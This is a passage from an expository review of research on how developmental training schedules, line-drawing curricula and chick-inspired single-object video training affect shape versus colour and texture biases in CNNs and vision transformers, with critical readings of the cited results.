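To separate the three dimensions, Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with every combination of them. The baseline scored 34% and the full medium schedule 85% in this experiment. Contrast alone reached 73%, about three-quarters of the total gain. Acuity alone reached 41%, and acuity with colour 44%. (The Methods section describes contrast alone as matching the full schedule, which these figures do not support.)

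The baseline's score averaged about 43% during training. Each combination had a single training run, so the small gains from acuity and colour could be chance, but the effect of contrast is too large to be.

Lu and colleagues argue that contrast matters because strong broad waves carry an object's structure, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. Blur removes only fine waves, so it leaves the weak broad ones. Their example images support this, but their experiment does not compare equal amounts of blur and contrast reduction. Human contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the network spends longer with reduced contrast than with strong blur. The contrast threshold also removes many fine waves, since these tend to be weak in photographs. Applying blur and contrast reduction for equally long, and at strengths that remove equal amounts of texture, would show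 whether contrast has a special role.

### Order or exposure

A network on this schedule sees many degraded images, and that exposure alone could change its preference for shape or texture, whatever the order. To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues shuffled the levels of acuity, contrast and colour over time. In three training runs of each kind, the chronological schedule produced more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the shuffled one during the middle and later parts of training, so order has an effect beyond exposure to degraded images.

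In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test with more controls. They trained networks without labels on videos of objects, using five stages from nearly grey to full colour and five from blurred to sharp. They compared this with training on the same stages shuffled or reversed, and with training on only the first or last stage.

A ResNet trained with SimCLR on the colour schedule had an error score of 84.8 on corrupted images, where lower is better. Training in full colour throughout gave 90.8. Shuffling the stages gave 87.3, so mixing in weakly coloured images at random lowered the score by 3.5 points, and putting them first lowered it by another 2.5. The reverse order, which ended with weak colour, gave 94.1, worse than full colour throughout.

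Cai and colleagues found a much smaller effect on shape than Lu and colleagues did. They used the colour and blur stages for the first 30% of training and standard augmentation for the rest. Their networks learned from video recorded by a head camera on one young child. The training objective also encouraged the networks to respond similarly to neighbouring video frames, which the standard training did not.

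| Network | Staged: shape score (%) | Shuffled (%) | Standard training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SimCLR | 45.1 | 34.2 | 41.1 |
| ViT, SimCLR | 29.1 | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, DINO | 24.0 | 21.7 | 19.3 |
| ViT, DINO | 19.2 | 10.1 | 19.1 |

The staged version beat the shuffled one in all four networks, but its lead over standard training ranged from almost nothing to 9.3 points. The test used only three of the 16 cue-conflict categories, and the standard errors were as high as 4.6 points. Cai and colleagues overstate these results when they say that their schedule induces "strong shape-based inductive biases".

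Their schedule has no contrast stage, so based on Lu and colleagues' ablation, it should have a small effect on shape. Both studies found that order matters, and together they suggest that colour and blur schedules improve robustness more than they change the preference between shape and texture.

The table also compares the two architectures on the same video. With SimCLR and standard training, the ResNet scored more than twice as high as the ViT, the reverse of the usual result for supervised networks. With DINO, their scores were level. Three categories are too few to rank the architectures, but ViTs evidently do not always favour shape more than ResNets do.

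### Line drawings first

A more drastic approach is to begin training on images without colour or surface detail. In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) converted the photographs in STL-10, a small ten-category dataset, into line drawings. They trained ResNet-18 on the drawings and then on the colour photographs, or in the opposite order.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on drawings (%) |
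|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8 | 16.7 |
| Drawings only | 10.7 | 62.6 |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6 | 29.5 |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4 | 66.9 |

Training first on drawings improved accuracy on photographs by 4.8 points. The network needed only 70% of the photographs to match one trained on all of them without drawings. Starting with images in the style of Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso helped less, so the benefit of drawings does not come only from having a second version of each photograph. On ImageNet, with a different CNN, the gain was only one point.

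Li, Liu and Lee conclude that features learned from drawings transfer better than features learned from photographs. Their table only partly supports this, because training on photographs first improved accuracy on drawings by 4.3 points, nearly as much as training on drawings first improved accuracy on photographs. The order of training made a clearer difference to how much the networks forgot. The network trained first on drawings kept almost half its accuracy on them after training on photographs, while the network trained first on photographs fell almost to chance on photographs after training on drawings.

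In the *Science* study, the network that began with greyscale did best on greyscale, whereas the networks here did best on whatever they had trained on last. A likely reason is that what a network learns early lasts only if it remains useful later. A rule based on brightness probably works equally well on colour images, so later training changes it little, but a rule for thin black lines on white needs much more revision before it works on photographs.

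### Whether a schedule counts as data or as a prior

A schedule adds no new objects, surfaces or scenes, and it does not change the network's design. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) treats a decreasing-blur schedule as curriculum learning, which usually means training on easy examples before hard ones. The term describes the method but does not explain its effect. Blur removes evidence about an object's category, so the early images are not obviously easier to classify.

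Exposure to degraded images makes colour or fine texture less reliable across the whole training set, as a fixed augmentation would. The order of training doesn't change which images are in the set, so it must have its effect through the weights carried from one stage to the next. By the time the images are sharp, outline and peel both predict "lemon", but the earlier stages have already made it easier for the network to learn to use the outline. This is an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, although it comes from training rather than the architecture.

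Lu and colleagues took their curves from measurements of human vision, then chose the speed and contrast settings by their effect on networks. The schedule is therefore a prior supplied by people. Like augmentation, it acts through the training images, so later training can overwrite it. An artificial retina that filtered every image would keep acting after training. But the schedule's weaker influence is an advantage when the prior is partly wrong, because a network that first sees tomatoes in grey can still learn from later colour photographs that red ones are ripe.

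## December 2025: both architectures trained in a one-object world

All the training sets described so far contain several kinds of object. Psychologists have also raised newly hatched chicks in rooms where the only thing to look at was a virtual object, and the chicks still learned to recognise it from new angles. Because the researchers controlled everything the chicks saw, they could later give a CNN and a ViT nearly the same views and compare what the two architectures learned.

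### Chicks raised with one object

In controlled rearing, researchers decide what an animal experiences from birth and then test what it has learned. Chicks suit this method because they walk on their first day and can grow up without a parent. They also imprint, becoming attached to something they see soon after hatching and staying close to it. Researchers can therefore test what a chick recognises by showing it two objects and recording which one it approaches.

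The psychologist Justin Wood published the main experiment in 2013, and *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Thirty-five chicks hatched in darkness, and Wood put each one in its own white chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with screens on two opposite walls. For the first week, the screens showed one object turning back and forth through 60°. In the second week, one screen showed this object from one of 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks chose the object they knew 79% of the time from the familiar angles and 69% of the time from new ones, compared with 50% for guessing, according to *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021).

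### The same room for CNNs and ViTs

Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual agent saw as it wandered around. They trained a CNN, ResNet-18, without labels on 10,000 of these images, all showing the same object from the same 60° range. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. CNNs trained with a contrastive objective did about as well as the chicks, even when the classifier was trained on only one range of angles. Unlike the chicks, the classifier was given labelled images of both objects.

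Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave ViTs the same task and trained them on 80,000 images, equal to a little over two hours of video at ten frames a second. The ViTs also matched the chicks, although CNNs with the same objective beat the ViTs by 7.3%. A ViT can therefore learn to recognise an object from new angles without seeing many different objects.

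The 2024 study measured how much of this ability comes from architecture alone. With random weights, a 10-layer CNN scored 60.1% and a 34-layer CNN 76.1%, while untrained ViTs of all sizes did about equally well. After contrastive training in the virtual chamber, the 10-layer CNN reached 88.9%, but the 34-layer CNN improved by only 4.2 points. More convolutional layers can therefore partly replace learning on this task, though the trained 10-layer CNN outperformed the 34-layer CNN with or without training.

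These tests measured whether a network could tell two objects apart from new angles. They did not set shape against colour.

### Learning from neighbouring frames

Pandey, Wood and Wood added that comparison in *Computational origins of shape perception* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, December 2025). They copied a second chick experiment, which Wood had published in 2014. The object in that experiment had two faces, each with its own shape and colour, and rotated fully every six seconds. Even the chicks' food was loose grain, which has no fixed shape.

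The networks learned by *contrastive learning through time*, a version of contrastive training in which the matching views are neighbouring frames of a video instead of two altered copies of one photograph. If z with subscript t is the vector for the frame at time t, the penalty in the 2023 version is

$$\ell_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+1})/\tau)+\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+2})/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq t}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_k)/\tau)}$$

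Here sim and τ mean the same as in SimCLR's penalty. Training makes each frame's vector similar to those of the next two frames and dissimilar to those of the other frames in the batch. Over three frames, about 300 milliseconds, the agent's view shifts slightly but the object stays the same. The network can therefore learn which changes in an image do not change the object.

The 2025 study added five common augmentations in its main experiments, while the 2023 study did not alter the frames. The 2025 program cropped every image, shifted the colours of 80%, mirrored 50%, blurred 50% and turned 20% grey. These alterations greatly affected the results.

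### Sixteen objects and two scores

The test used 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. Pandey and colleagues passed one image of each through the frozen network, took the vector from its last layer and subtracted the average of all 16 vectors. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. The shape score is the average similarity of objects with the same shape:

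$$\text{score}_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\mathrm{sim}(z_i-\bar z,\;z_j-\bar z)$$

Here P is the set of pairs with the same shape, and z̄ is the average vector. The colour score is the same calculation for pairs with the same colour. Grouping a red cube with a blue cube raises a network's shape score, while grouping the red cube with a red cone raises its colour score.

It helps to know what these scores would be for a network that grouped the objects by neither cue. The published figures fit an average that includes each object's similarity to itself, which is always 1. (Without it, perfect grouping by colour would give a shape score of about −0.33, but the lowest reported score is 0.01.) On that reading, a network that grouped perfectly by colour would score 1 for colour and 0 for shape. If a network treated all 16 objects as equally different, subtracting the average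 would make the similarity of any two objects −1/15. Each score would then be

$$\frac{1+3\times(-1/15)}{4}=0.2$$

because each object shares its shape with itself and three others. A score near 0.2 on both cues therefore means no grouping by either, and a shape score of 0.07 means that colour dominates.

Untrained ViTs had shape scores of 0.07 or 0.08 and colour scores of 0.90 or 0.91. The untrained CNN's scores were only slightly less extreme, at 0.18 and 0.78. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that colour was the easiest cue to decode from untrained CNNs. Colour probably dominates because turning a red cube blue changes every pixel of the object, while replacing it with a red cone of similar size changes only some of them. The CNN's scores also show that convolution alone does not make a network group objects by shape.

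Pandey and colleagues first trained ViTs on video from cameras that graduate students wore during their daily activities. After this training, a ViT with six blocks and six attention heads scored 0.71 for shape and 0.21 for colour. It scored similarly on a second set of more realistic objects, with 0.70 and 0.15. Training had reversed the preference, but the video contained too many objects and places to tell which part of the experience was responsible.

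### Fewer views of the same object

The virtual chamber let the team change one part of that experience at a time. In the full condition, the agent walked to a random position while looking at the object, then turned its head in several directions for 9.5 seconds before choosing another position. Four other conditions restricted the views:

- The agent walked around but kept its head still at each stop.
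- It jumped between 49 positions on a grid, so it never saw the views in between.
- It jumped between seven positions in a line towards the object, so its distance changed but it never moved sideways.
- It jumped between seven positions in a line across the chamber, so it moved sideways but never closer or further away.

In a final condition, the team kept all the images from the full condition and shuffled their order. Every condition used 80,000 images. The table gives the shape score followed by the colour score for ViTs of three sizes and a 10-layer CNN.

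| Training | ViT, 3 blocks | ViT, 6 blocks | ViT, 9 blocks | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Full exploration | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| Jumps between 49 positions | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Only closer and further away | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
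| Only side to side | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| Shuffled frames | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.84 |

After training on a single object with full exploration, both architectures grouped new objects by shape. The six-block ViT scored higher for shape after this training than after training on the students' video, so it did not need a variety of objects. Pandey and colleagues attribute the shape grouping to *view diversity*, the range of positions and angles from which a network sees the same object.

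Under the restricted conditions, the CNN's shape score never fell below 0.94, but the two larger ViTs' scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.27. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the CNN's built-in spatial priors reduce its need for varied views. A plausible reason is that a CNN's shared filters detect the same edges wherever the object appears. In a ViT, moving the object a few pixels changes how its outline falls across the patches, so the network has to learn from examples that both patterns show the same object.

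### Losing colour without gaining shape

Shape scores rose from 0.07 to about 0.25 in the ViTs trained on restricted views, which is close to the 0.2 expected from a network that does not group objects by shape or colour. Pandey and colleagues describe these ViTs as having "partial sensitivity to shape", partly because of this rise. But when colour stops dominating, the shape score rises towards 0.2 even if the network has learned nothing about shape. The nine-block ViT shows this most clearly. Its shape and colour scores were all between 0.18 and 0.25 in the four restricted conditions, so training had removed its grouping by colour without producing grouping by shape.

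In the three-block ViT, by contrast, the shape score exceeded the colour score in all four restricted conditions. It was 0.86 with side-to-side views alone and 0.62 with full exploration. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the team trained ten more networks of this size in each of those two conditions. Nine of the ten with full exploration learned to group by shape, compared with four of the ten with side-to-side views only. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Varied views therefore probably make shape grouping more reliable in this network, but they are not essential.

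The size of a ViT seems to affect how many views it needs. With restricted views, the three-block ViT did better than the larger ones, perhaps because larger networks can match neighbouring frames by memorising details of the few positions they have seen. Pandey and colleagues emphasise the opposite effect, concluding that networks must be large enough to learn shape. Their smallest ViT, with one block, still grouped mainly by colour after full exploration (0.26 for shape and 0.66 for colour). Both effects may exist, in which case middle-sized networks would do best when views are scarce.

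### Whether only the architecture differed

Pandey and colleagues write that the CNNs "differed from the transformers only in architecture". Their own training settings contradict this.

| | CNN | ViT, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 7.9 | 36.4 |
| Images per batch | 512 | 128 |
| Learning rate | Warm-up over the first 5 passes | Constant |

The CNN has fewer weights than even the three-block ViT, which has 16.9 million. The ViT results suggest that smaller networks need fewer views, so size could explain part of the CNN's advantage. Size cannot explain all of it, because the one-block ViT has only 5.8 million weights and did not group by shape even with full exploration.

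Batch size matters more here than in ordinary training because the penalty pushes each frame away from the others in its batch, so the batch determines which images the network has to tell apart. The team passed the frames to the networks in order, which implies that each batch was an unbroken stretch of video. If so, a ViT's batch of 128 frames covers 12.8 seconds and a CNN's batch of 512 covers 51.2 seconds. An agent that spends 9.5 seconds at each stop visits one or two more positions during a ViT's batch and about five more during a CNN's. The CNN therefore compared views from more places at each training step, even in the conditions meant to limit view diversity.

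This could be a large advantage. If nearly all the frames in a batch come from the same position, a network can tell them apart by the angle of the agent's head and has less need to encode the object's shape. A fair comparison would train a CNN and a ViT with similar numbers of weights, using the same batch size and learning rate. Without that comparison, the results support the idea that convolution can replace some view diversity but do not establish how much.

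The CNN result held when the team repeated all the conditions with another object in the chamber, so it is unlikely to depend on the first object's shapes and colours. However, the second comparison had the same differences in training.

### Why shuffling the frames stops learning

Shuffling left the CNN with a shape score of 0.14, slightly below its untrained score. The images were the same as in the full condition, so training on many views is not enough without information about which ones belong together.

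Neighbouring frames normally provide this information. After shuffling, the frame after a close view of one face may show the other face from a distance, or an empty wall. The objective still rewards the network for giving these two frames similar vectors and for pushing away other frames that may show the same face. Because the images don't predict which frames will be partners, and the partners change each time the team reshuffles, training has no consistent pattern to reinforce.

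Pandey and colleagues' experiment shows that contrastive learning through time needs continuity in time, which follows almost directly from its objective. They infer that this continuity drives the learning of shape, but the experiment does not show that a network needs it to learn shape. Ordinary SimCLR pairs two altered versions of the same image, so shuffling the images would not affect its pairs. The SimCLR network that reached 88.9% in the 2024 study learned from single images without using their order.

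The team tested two methods that do not use time. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, learned to group partly by shape. GreedyInfoMax, which trains each part of a network separately, continued to group by colour. Neither pairs two altered versions of a whole image the way SimCLR does. Training SimCLR on single frames from the chamber and measuring its shape and colour scores would better test whether time is necessary.

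### Colour jitter and greyscale are necessary for the ViTs

View diversity alone also cannot explain the change from colour to shape. Pandey and colleagues trained ViTs on the students' video again, with one augmentation or none. The frames stayed in order, so the ViTs could still learn from neighbouring views of many objects.

| Augmentation | Shape score, ViT with 6 blocks | Colour score, ViT with 6 blocks |
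|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Blur | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Mirror flip | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Random crop | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Greyscale | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Colour jitter | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| All five | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Without augmentation, the trained ViT grouped by colour as strongly as an untrained one. Blur, flips and crops did not change this, but either greyscale or colour jitter alone reversed it. The pattern was the same for all four ViT sizes and in two other collections of head-camera video.

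The objective explains the difference. An object has the same colour in neighbouring frames, so a network can match the frames by colour without learning anything about shape. Colour jitter can turn the object green in one frame and purple in the next, but its shape stays the same, so the network does better by matching shape. Greyscale has a similar effect because the program converts only some of the images, so the network often has to match a grey frame with a coloured one.

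Chen and colleagues had found the same colour shortcut when they developed SimCLR. The December 2025 result also fits the experiments in which colour was easier to learn than shape, and shows that two hours of varied, natural views do not remove that advantage. Either the designers have to build in the knowledge that an object's colour can change, or the training images have to show it.

Blur had no effect here, although it made networks rely more on shape in Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's experiments. Those experiments pitted shape against texture, which blur weakens. The 16 objects here differ in shape and colour, and a plain red cube stays red when blurred. The augmentation results therefore apply to the preference for shape over colour and do not show whether these ViTs would choose shape over texture.

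The single-augmentation results also weaken the claim that small networks cannot learn shape. After training on the students' video, the one-block ViT scored 0.14 for shape with all five augmentations but 0.84 with colour jitter alone, so it had enough capacity to group objects by shape. The combination of augmentations may have made the task too hard for it, for example because cropping and blurring removed parts of the outline while jitter made colour unreliable.

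### No CNN without colour augmentation

All the CNNs in the table of restricted views were trained with both greyscale and colour jitter. Pandey and colleagues tested single augmentations only on ViTs trained with the head-camera videos. They report no shape or colour scores for a CNN trained without colour augmentation.

The earlier studies do not fill this gap. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, CNNs and ViTs that learned through time in the one-object chamber, without any augmentation, could recognise the object from new angles. But the researchers tested whether the networks could tell two objects apart, which a network might do while still grouping most objects by colour.

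Without that experiment, it is unclear how much of the CNN's preference for shape comes from convolution. A CNN trained without colour jitter might well keep grouping objects by colour, since an ordinary convolutional filter can detect yellow as easily as an edge. The CNN's success with restricted views suggests that a spatial prior can replace some variety in position and angle, but it is not evidence that the prior can replace variety in colour, because every condition included colour jitter.

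The shuffled condition shows that augmentation alone is not enough either. The shuffled CNN was trained on the same randomly coloured images but without matching pairs, so it could not learn that a green object and a purple one were the same thing. In these experiments, the networks needed both altered colours and a way to connect different views.

### An eye with a small patch of colour

Animals have no program that recolours what they see, so Pandey and colleagues looked for something in the eye that could have a similar effect. About 95% of the light-sensitive cells in a human retina are rods, which do not distinguish colours. Cones, which do, are densest in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina.

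The team built a simple artificial retina that kept colour inside a circle at the centre of each frame and made everything else grey. Each frame was 320 by 320 pixels before the program reduced it to 64 by 64. They trained ViTs on the students' video through retinas with circles of different sizes, using no other augmentation, and tested them on ordinary colour images. The table shows the six-block ViT's results and the share of each frame that the circle covers.

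| Radius of the colour circle (pixels) | Share of the frame in colour (%) | Shape score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 120 | 44 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The team estimates that the smallest circle, with a radius of 7.5 pixels, is the closest match to the human eye. When trained with this circle, ViTs with three, six and nine blocks all scored higher for shape than for colour, although the difference was not statistically significant in the six-block ViT. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the human retina can provide the kind of variation a network needs to learn shape.

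A simpler explanation also fits these figures. After the program shrinks the frame, the smallest circle is only about three pixels wide, so the network learns from almost entirely grey video and has little opportunity to learn to rely on colour, whether or not its input resembles an eye's. It gets even better results with no colour at all.

More surprisingly, colour in less than 3% of the frame was enough for the ViT to group almost entirely by colour. The colour at the centre probably changes little between neighbouring frames but differs between scenes, so the network relied on it as an easy way to match frames. The comparison with people is also less convincing because human cones are not confined to the fovea, as Pandey and colleagues point out, and human eyes move to bring different parts of a scene into colour.

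A more realistic retina included such movements. It shifted the colour region to the part of the frame with the most motion, enlarged the centre, and blurred and distorted the edges. It also had a little colour outside the centre. The team trained three-block ViTs with circles of 15 and 30 pixels and combined the results.

On the original 16 objects, the shape and colour scores were both 0.44. Shape scored higher than colour on a second set of simple objects (0.47 against 0.23) and on the realistic objects (0.60 against 0.18). These ViTs learned much more about shape than those with the simple retina and a circle of 30 pixels. One possible reason is that an object can be coloured in one frame and grey in the next as the centre moves, which would act like the greyscale augmentation. But the team changed many features at once and notes that further studies would have to vary them separately.

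This retina is a prior applied through the images, like the gradual schedules that imitate a baby's developing vision, but it stays the same throughout training.

### What the chicks may have known already

The networks show that an animal could learn to group objects by shape from the views available in Wood's chamber, but not that chicks learn this way. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that their combination of learning method, experience and sensors is sufficient but may not be necessary.

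Wood's 2014 experiment also differed from the networks' test, because it examined whether chicks learn which colour goes with which shape, an ability psychologists call visual binding. Binding requires remembering both properties. The CNN trained with full exploration had a colour score of only 0.03, so it had largely stopped distinguishing objects by colour. A network like this might do worse than a chick at noticing that two faces had swapped colours.

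Another experiment shows a clearer difference between CNNs and chicks. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, Pandey, Wood and Wood gave both kinds of object to networks that learned through time. ViTs trained on line drawings failed, as the chicks had, but CNNs succeeded. The CNNs could again learn from images that lacked something the ViTs needed, which made them poorer models of a chick.

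Chicks still begin with some preferences of their own. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, offered newly hatched chicks a choice between coloured circles during their first two hours of vision. The chicks preferred red to yellow (64.9%) and blue to green (55.4%), where 50% would mean no preference. They had never seen a colour before, so these preferences could not have come from visual experience.

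The preferences also affected what the chicks learned. Wang and colleagues raised chicks with a moving circle of one colour for a day, then tested them with that colour and others. Chicks raised with yellow showed almost no change in preference across the range from red to yellow, and chicks raised with red preferred a slightly different red to the one they knew. If learning depended only on experience, the chicks should have liked the familiar colour best and other colours less the more they differed from it.

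Wang and colleagues explain this with a model in which a chick starts with a preference for each colour and updates it with experience. At each step, the model multiplies the preference for a colour by 1 + αw, where α is the speed of learning and w is largest for the colour in view. The preference for red starts high, so the chick quickly forms a clear attachment. The preference for yellow starts lower and needs more exposure to catch up. The starting preferences are a built-in prior that data can override, much like the convolutional initialisation that ConViT can lose during training.

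The experiment compared colours with one another, so it does not show whether newborn chicks prefer colour to shape, and they may still learn to group objects by shape. But it is evidence against the view that newborn chicks are general learners with no built-in visual preferences. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that young chicks are drawn to stuffed hens, hollow objects and face-like patterns, which suggests that some early preferences concern form as well as colour.

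Some of a chick's prior could come from something like training. Waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina before hatching, and Pandey, Lee and colleagues suggest that these could turn a general learning system into one organised like a CNN, with units that each respond to a small area of the image. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) takes up this idea using transformers. If the idea is right, a chick sees its first object with a visual system that already has some of a CNN's structure. The line drawings are a problem for this account because CNNs could learn from them but chicks could not.
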